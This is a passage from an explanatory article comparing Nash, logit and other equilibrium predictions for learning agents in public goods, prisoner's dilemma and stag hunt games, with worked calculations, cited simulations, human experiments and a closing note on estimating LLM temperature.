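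The first model earns about 1.09 this way. If it contributed nothing, the second model wouldn't contribute either, and the third would contribute 1 to avoid the penalty, leaving the first with 0.6.

This result differs from the paper's theorem, in which every model contributes the maximum. The theorem requires each model to get back more from the shared reward than it contributes, for every unit. In the linear game, this means a return per unit above 1, which leaves no conflict of interest. The worked case, with a return of 0.6, is more interesting because the conflict remains and the order of play partly overcomes it.

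Liang and colleagues report how well the group did on its tasks, but not whether the trained models contributed what the calculation predicts. In one comparison, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 93 percent with the new rewards and 79 percent without them. A group's accuracy can improve without any of its members being at the calculated equilibrium.

Training also left the language models unchanged. It adjusted small controllers that chose settings such as temperature and maximum length, and it used a different target and penalty from the worked case. A model can't simply choose the quality of its output the way a player chooses how many tokens to contribute. In the worked case, the last model should contribute fully, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell as low as 61 percent when the smallest model went last. To test the prediction, a researcher would have to record each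 model's score at each position and compare it with the best score that model could have achieved there.

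## Does any other prediction do better than Nash?

Many of the learners described so far deviated from the Nash equilibrium in regular ways. For example, agents with a higher temperature contributed more, and some pairs that started with high estimates for cooperating kept cooperating. A prediction that accounts for how agents learn might therefore do better than one based on payoffs alone, but it also requires more information, such as the agents' temperature or starting estimates.

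### Logit equilibrium

At a logit equilibrium, every agent favours better actions without always choosing the best one. Q-learners that choose by temperature are at such an equilibrium whenever their estimates have stopped changing. On average, an estimate stops changing only when it equals what the action earns against the other agents' current behaviour. (Future rewards again add the same amount to every estimate, so they can be left out.) The exponential rule turns these values into probabilities. With two actions, an agent contributes with probability

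1 / (1 + exp(gap / T))

where T is the temperature and the gap is how much more the agent earns on average by keeping its token than by contributing it.

The four-agent linear game with a multiplier of 1.6 has a return per unit of 0.4, and the gap is always 0.6. The table gives the predicted contribution rate for this game and for a version with a return of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1.

| Temperature | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.9 |
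|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 27% |

The Nash prediction is zero contribution in all six cases. The logit prediction is higher when the return is higher, because contributing by mistake then lowers an agent's payoff less. It also fits the population that Hu and colleagues simulated, where defection levelled off at about 70 percent, close to the predicted 73 percent.

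In most games, the difference in payoff between actions depends on what the other agents do, so the researcher has to find probabilities that are consistent with one another. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. When the other agent cooperates with probability p, defecting therefore earns 1 + p more than cooperating. At a temperature of 1, p must equal 1 / (1 + exp(1 + p)) for both agents, so each cooperates about 23 percent of the time.

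A logit equilibrium is also an exact Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which Hussain and colleagues give each agent a bonus equal to T times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. An agent that contributes 23 percent of the time in the linear game gives up 0.14 tokens per round, but the bonus more than makes up for the loss. A researcher who retrained one agent on the original payoffs would therefore measure a gain of 0.14 tokens per round, even though the group was behaving exactly as logit equilibrium predicted.

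### Where the logit prediction fails

In the linear game, the formula can't give a contribution rate above 50 percent at any temperature, so it can't account for the 85 percent that Mintz and Fu reported. It can match any rate below 50 percent if the temperature is chosen to fit, so such a rate tests the formula only if the researcher knows the temperature beforehand.

The formula also leaves out starting estimates. It doesn't cover the cooperative resting state of Q-learners that explore at a fixed rate, and it can fail even for agents that choose by temperature. Goll and colleagues simulated pairs of such agents with no memory, a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. When the agents ignored the future, they settled near the predicted 23 percent from every starting point tested. With a discount factor of 0.8, they didn't settle. In one run, the agents started by cooperating 90 and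 70 percent of the time, appeared to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million rounds, and then oscillated endlessly.

Outdated estimates explain the long cooperative phase. At a discount factor of 0.8, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15. If an agent's estimate for defecting is still near zero, it defects only about once in three million rounds, so it rarely corrects that estimate. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate for cooperating would be 3, and the agent would defect in about 5 percent of rounds.

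The oscillations have a similar cause. Once one agent defects nearly all the time, it rarely updates its estimate of the value of cooperating, which is too low. When that estimate rises, the agent cooperates more. This raises the other agent's earnings, mostly those from defecting, so the other agent stops cooperating and the two swap roles. Goll and colleagues calculate that at this temperature, the logit equilibrium is stable only for discount factors below about 0.75.

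Two modified versions of Q-learning do approach the logit equilibrium. One makes larger updates for rarely used actions, and the other collects thousands of rounds of experience before each update. The convergence theorem of Hussain and colleagues applies to learners like these, whose estimates all adjust at the same pace, so it doesn't cover ordinary Q-learning.

### Which equilibrium does noise favour?

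When a game has several equilibria, random fluctuations in learning can move agents from one to another. In the stag hunt studied by Geng and colleagues, two agents earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that agent earns nothing and the other earns 2. Both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. Cooperation is called risk-dominant because it earns more on average than defection, 2 rather than 1.5, against an agent that is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

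At low temperatures, logit equilibrium doesn't predict which of the two outcomes agents will reach, because there is a logit equilibrium close to each. It does predict one outcome if agents start at a high temperature and lower it slowly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes this as following a path of logit equilibria. At a very high temperature, both agents choose almost at random, so the risk-dominant action earns more and they begin to favour it. In this game, the path ends at mutual cooperation.

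At a constant exploration rate, the outcome depends on how easily agents leave each equilibrium. Geng and colleagues have agents play a batch of B rounds, average what they experienced, and then update their estimates. The random error in an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, just as a poll becomes more accurate with more respondents. If exploration is rare and the batches are still large enough to include some of it, the rate at which agents leave an equilibrium is roughly proportional to

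exp(−B × (gap / swing)² / α)

where α is the learning rate. The gap is the difference between the agent's two estimates. The swing is how much the reward for the unused action changes when the other agent happens to explore at the same time.

When both agents defect, the gap is 1 and the swing is 4, because an agent that tries cooperating usually earns nothing but occasionally earns 4. When both cooperate, the gap is 2 and the swing is only 1. Agents therefore leave defection much more easily than cooperation, and they spend most of their time cooperating. Leaving defection becomes rarer as batches grow, by a factor of about 500 for every ten rounds added at a learning rate of 0.1. In simulations that started with defection, agents with smaller batches switched to cooperation sooner, while those with large batches kept defecting.

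Geng and colleagues conclude that agents spend more time cooperating than defecting if cooperation is risk-dominant. Under their formula, this can also happen when defection is risk-dominant. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 2.8 instead of 4. Against an agent that chooses at random, cooperating earns 1.4 and defecting earns 1.5, so defection is risk-dominant. But the ratio of gap to swing is 0.36 under defection and 0.8 under cooperation, so the agents still leave defection more easily than cooperation. When both mostly defect, the lucky rounds in which both try cooperating make their estimates of what cooperating earns especially noisy.

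Another learning rule gives the opposite answer for the same payoffs. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) study agents that take turns comparing their payoff with what the other action would have earned, and are more likely to switch when the other action's advantage is larger. They derive exactly how often each outcome occurs in the long run. If the agents are fairly sensitive to payoff differences (a temperature of 0.1), both would defect about 88 percent of the time and both would cooperate about 12 percent. Because these agents know what the other action would have earned, lucky coincidences don't distort their estimates. In the linear game, which has only one equilibrium, the same calculation gives the logit prediction.

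The formula from Geng and colleagues also assumes self-play, in which both agents share one set of estimates and switch together. Separate learners might find it harder to leave defection, since one could start cooperating while the other was still defecting.

### Noise without a stable starting point

Agents leave an unstable resting point much faster. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) studies a game in which two agents compete for a prize. An aggressive agent takes it from a peaceful one, but two aggressive agents hurt each other. If both are aggressive half the time, neither gains by changing, yet any small difference between them grows until one is always aggressive and the other never is. Larger batches delay this split only slightly, because the time it takes grows with the logarithm of the batch size. Chance decides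 which agent gets which role. Chance may also decide who cleans the river when a pair of agents in Clean Up splits into a cleaner and a free-rider.

Noise can also help agents that remember earlier rounds cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, trained pairs with one round of memory on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the agents updated on exact averages, without sampling error, at most 40 to 50 percent of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When they updated on batches of about 2,000 or 4,000 rounds, the share rose above 80 percent. The shares playing grim or always defecting grew at first and then shrank, which suggests that agents left those strategies more easily than they left win-stay, lose-shift.

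Learning from single rounds also led to cooperation almost every time, but it took about a million rounds, compared with about 100,000 for learning from batches. The exploration and learning rates also differed, so this doesn't show that larger batches are faster. Not every kind of noise helps, since more exploration makes win-stay, lose-shift harder to keep stable. When a lone defector earns 1.5 times the reward for mutual cooperation, Barfuss and Meylahn's condition for stability requires a discount factor of about 0.5 if exploration is very rare and 0.93 at an exploration rate of 0.3.

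### Repeating changes that paid off

*Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* (Nax and Perc, 2015) models a simpler kind of learner, which looks back only one round. Each agent has a probability of contributing. If an agent has just switched actions and its payoff rose, it moves this probability a fixed step towards the new action. If its payoff fell, it moves the probability a step back towards the old one. If it repeated its action or its payoff stayed the same, the probability stays the same or drifts a step in either direction. A small share of updates ignore payoffs.

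Such an agent can't tell how much of a change in its payoff comes from its own action and how much from the actions of others. In the four-agent linear game, an agent that starts contributing loses 0.6, but gains 0.4 for each other agent that starts in the same round. If three free-riders start together, each one's payoff rises from 1 to 1.2. All three become more likely to contribute, although each would have earned 1.8 by keeping its token while the other two contributed.

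Nax and Perc use this to measure how robust an equilibrium is. An equilibrium is k-strong if no group of k agents or fewer can change together in a way that benefits all its members. Every Nash equilibrium is at least 1-strong. In the four-agent game, two agents that contribute together earn only 0.8 each, so free-riding is 2-strong but not 3-strong. With a return of 0.6, two contributors would earn 1.2 each, and free-riding would be only 1-strong. The Nash prediction is zero at both returns, but it takes a smaller coincidence to upset free-riding at the higher one. (For groups of 16, the paper puts the maximum strength at 17 minus the multiplier, which matches this definition only near the ends of the range.)

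In the simulations, agents that took small steps stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. Agents that took larger steps contributed more, especially when the return was high. People in experiments also contribute more when the return is higher. In logit equilibrium, this is because a mistake reduces an agent's payoff less, whereas in directional learning it is because fewer agents have to change together.

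The evidence that k-strength causes the contributions is weaker than the simulations suggest. Nax and Perc's theorem implies that contributions vanish as the share of random updates approaches zero, but the simulated agents eventually reached similar contribution levels even when random updates were extremely rare. One random update is enough to move an agent's probability of contributing off zero. Because agents that repeat their action also drift, that probability can then rise without any coincidence that raises payoffs.

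There is better evidence that people learn from their own payoffs. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, by Burton-Chellew and West, analysed 237 linear public goods games with 17,940 participants. The average contribution started at 49 percent and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. It fell faster in smaller groups and at lower returns, where players' own choices account for more of the variation in their payoffs and are easier to learn from. The researchers also ran an experiment in which people didn't know they were playing a public goods game or that others were involved. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds, but they ended just above 50 percent when the group had twelve members or the return was 0.8. In ordinary games, contributions also fell faster when players could see what others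 earned. Burton-Chellew and West take this as evidence against the view that people understand the game and stop contributing because they dislike being exploited. Comparisons across published games can't rule out such motives for every player, but the experiment with hidden rules shows that learning alone can produce the decline.

### Modelling the learning rule itself

A researcher can calculate how learners' estimates change instead of assuming where the learners end up. The equation that Hu and colleagues use tracks the share of a large population that holds each possible set of estimates. It closely matched their simulations of all three learning methods. In one test, agents chose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. The researchers changed the crowding limit from 60 to 20 percent of the population and later to 50 percent, and the equation's predictions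 stayed close to the agents' behavior through both changes.

Goll and colleagues do the same for two agents by updating the estimate for each action in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. Their model reproduces the long cooperative phase, the oscillations and the effect of starting estimates. It also shows that the cooperation is temporary, which a researcher couldn't tell from a million rounds of simulation. It doesn't predict exactly when a particular run will change, because that depends on chance.

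These models give the most detailed predictions, but each applies to only one learning rule and one group of settings. In Goll and colleagues' model, raising the discount factor from 0.7 to 0.8 replaces a stable contribution rate with oscillations. Hu and colleagues' equation must be set up again for each learning method, and it assumes that all agents learn the same way and no agent interacts only with its neighbours.

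### What each prediction requires

Every prediction in the table requires knowing the payoffs. The middle column lists what else a researcher must know before the agents start learning.

| Prediction | Also required | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | Where agents that best respond to one another could settle |
| Logit equilibrium | Temperature | How often agents choose each action, if their estimates are up to date |
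| Risk dominance | That learning stays noisy for long enough | Which of two equilibria agents favour, under some learning rules |
| Switching rates | Learning rule, learning rate and batch size | How easily agents leave each equilibrium |
| Directional learning | Step size and share of random updates | How much agents contribute if they compare only the last two rounds |
| Model of the learning rule | The rule, all its settings and the starting estimates | The whole course of learning, apart from chance |

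A researcher who programs the agents has all this information, but someone who only observes them usually doesn't, and designers who compete with each other may change the settings. Couto and colleagues let agents' sensitivity to payoffs evolve, with more successful agents leaving more offspring. In the prisoner's dilemma, sensitivity kept rising, which brings behaviour closer to the Nash equilibrium. In many games where each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, sensitivity stopped rising at a moderate level, because less sensitive agents could push more sensitive ones into the less profitable role. Even after long competition, the Nash equilibrium would therefore predict these agents' behaviour imperfectly.

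For language models, the temperature in the logit formula is especially hard to determine. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates it from the models' choices and explains that the result depends on the units of payment. If an experimenter stated the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars and a model behaved identically, its estimated temperature would be 100 times as high. The estimate also mixes the model's response to payoffs with the sampling temperature, a separate setting for how randomly it picks words. According to the paper, separating the two would require the probabilities the model assigns to each possible word.
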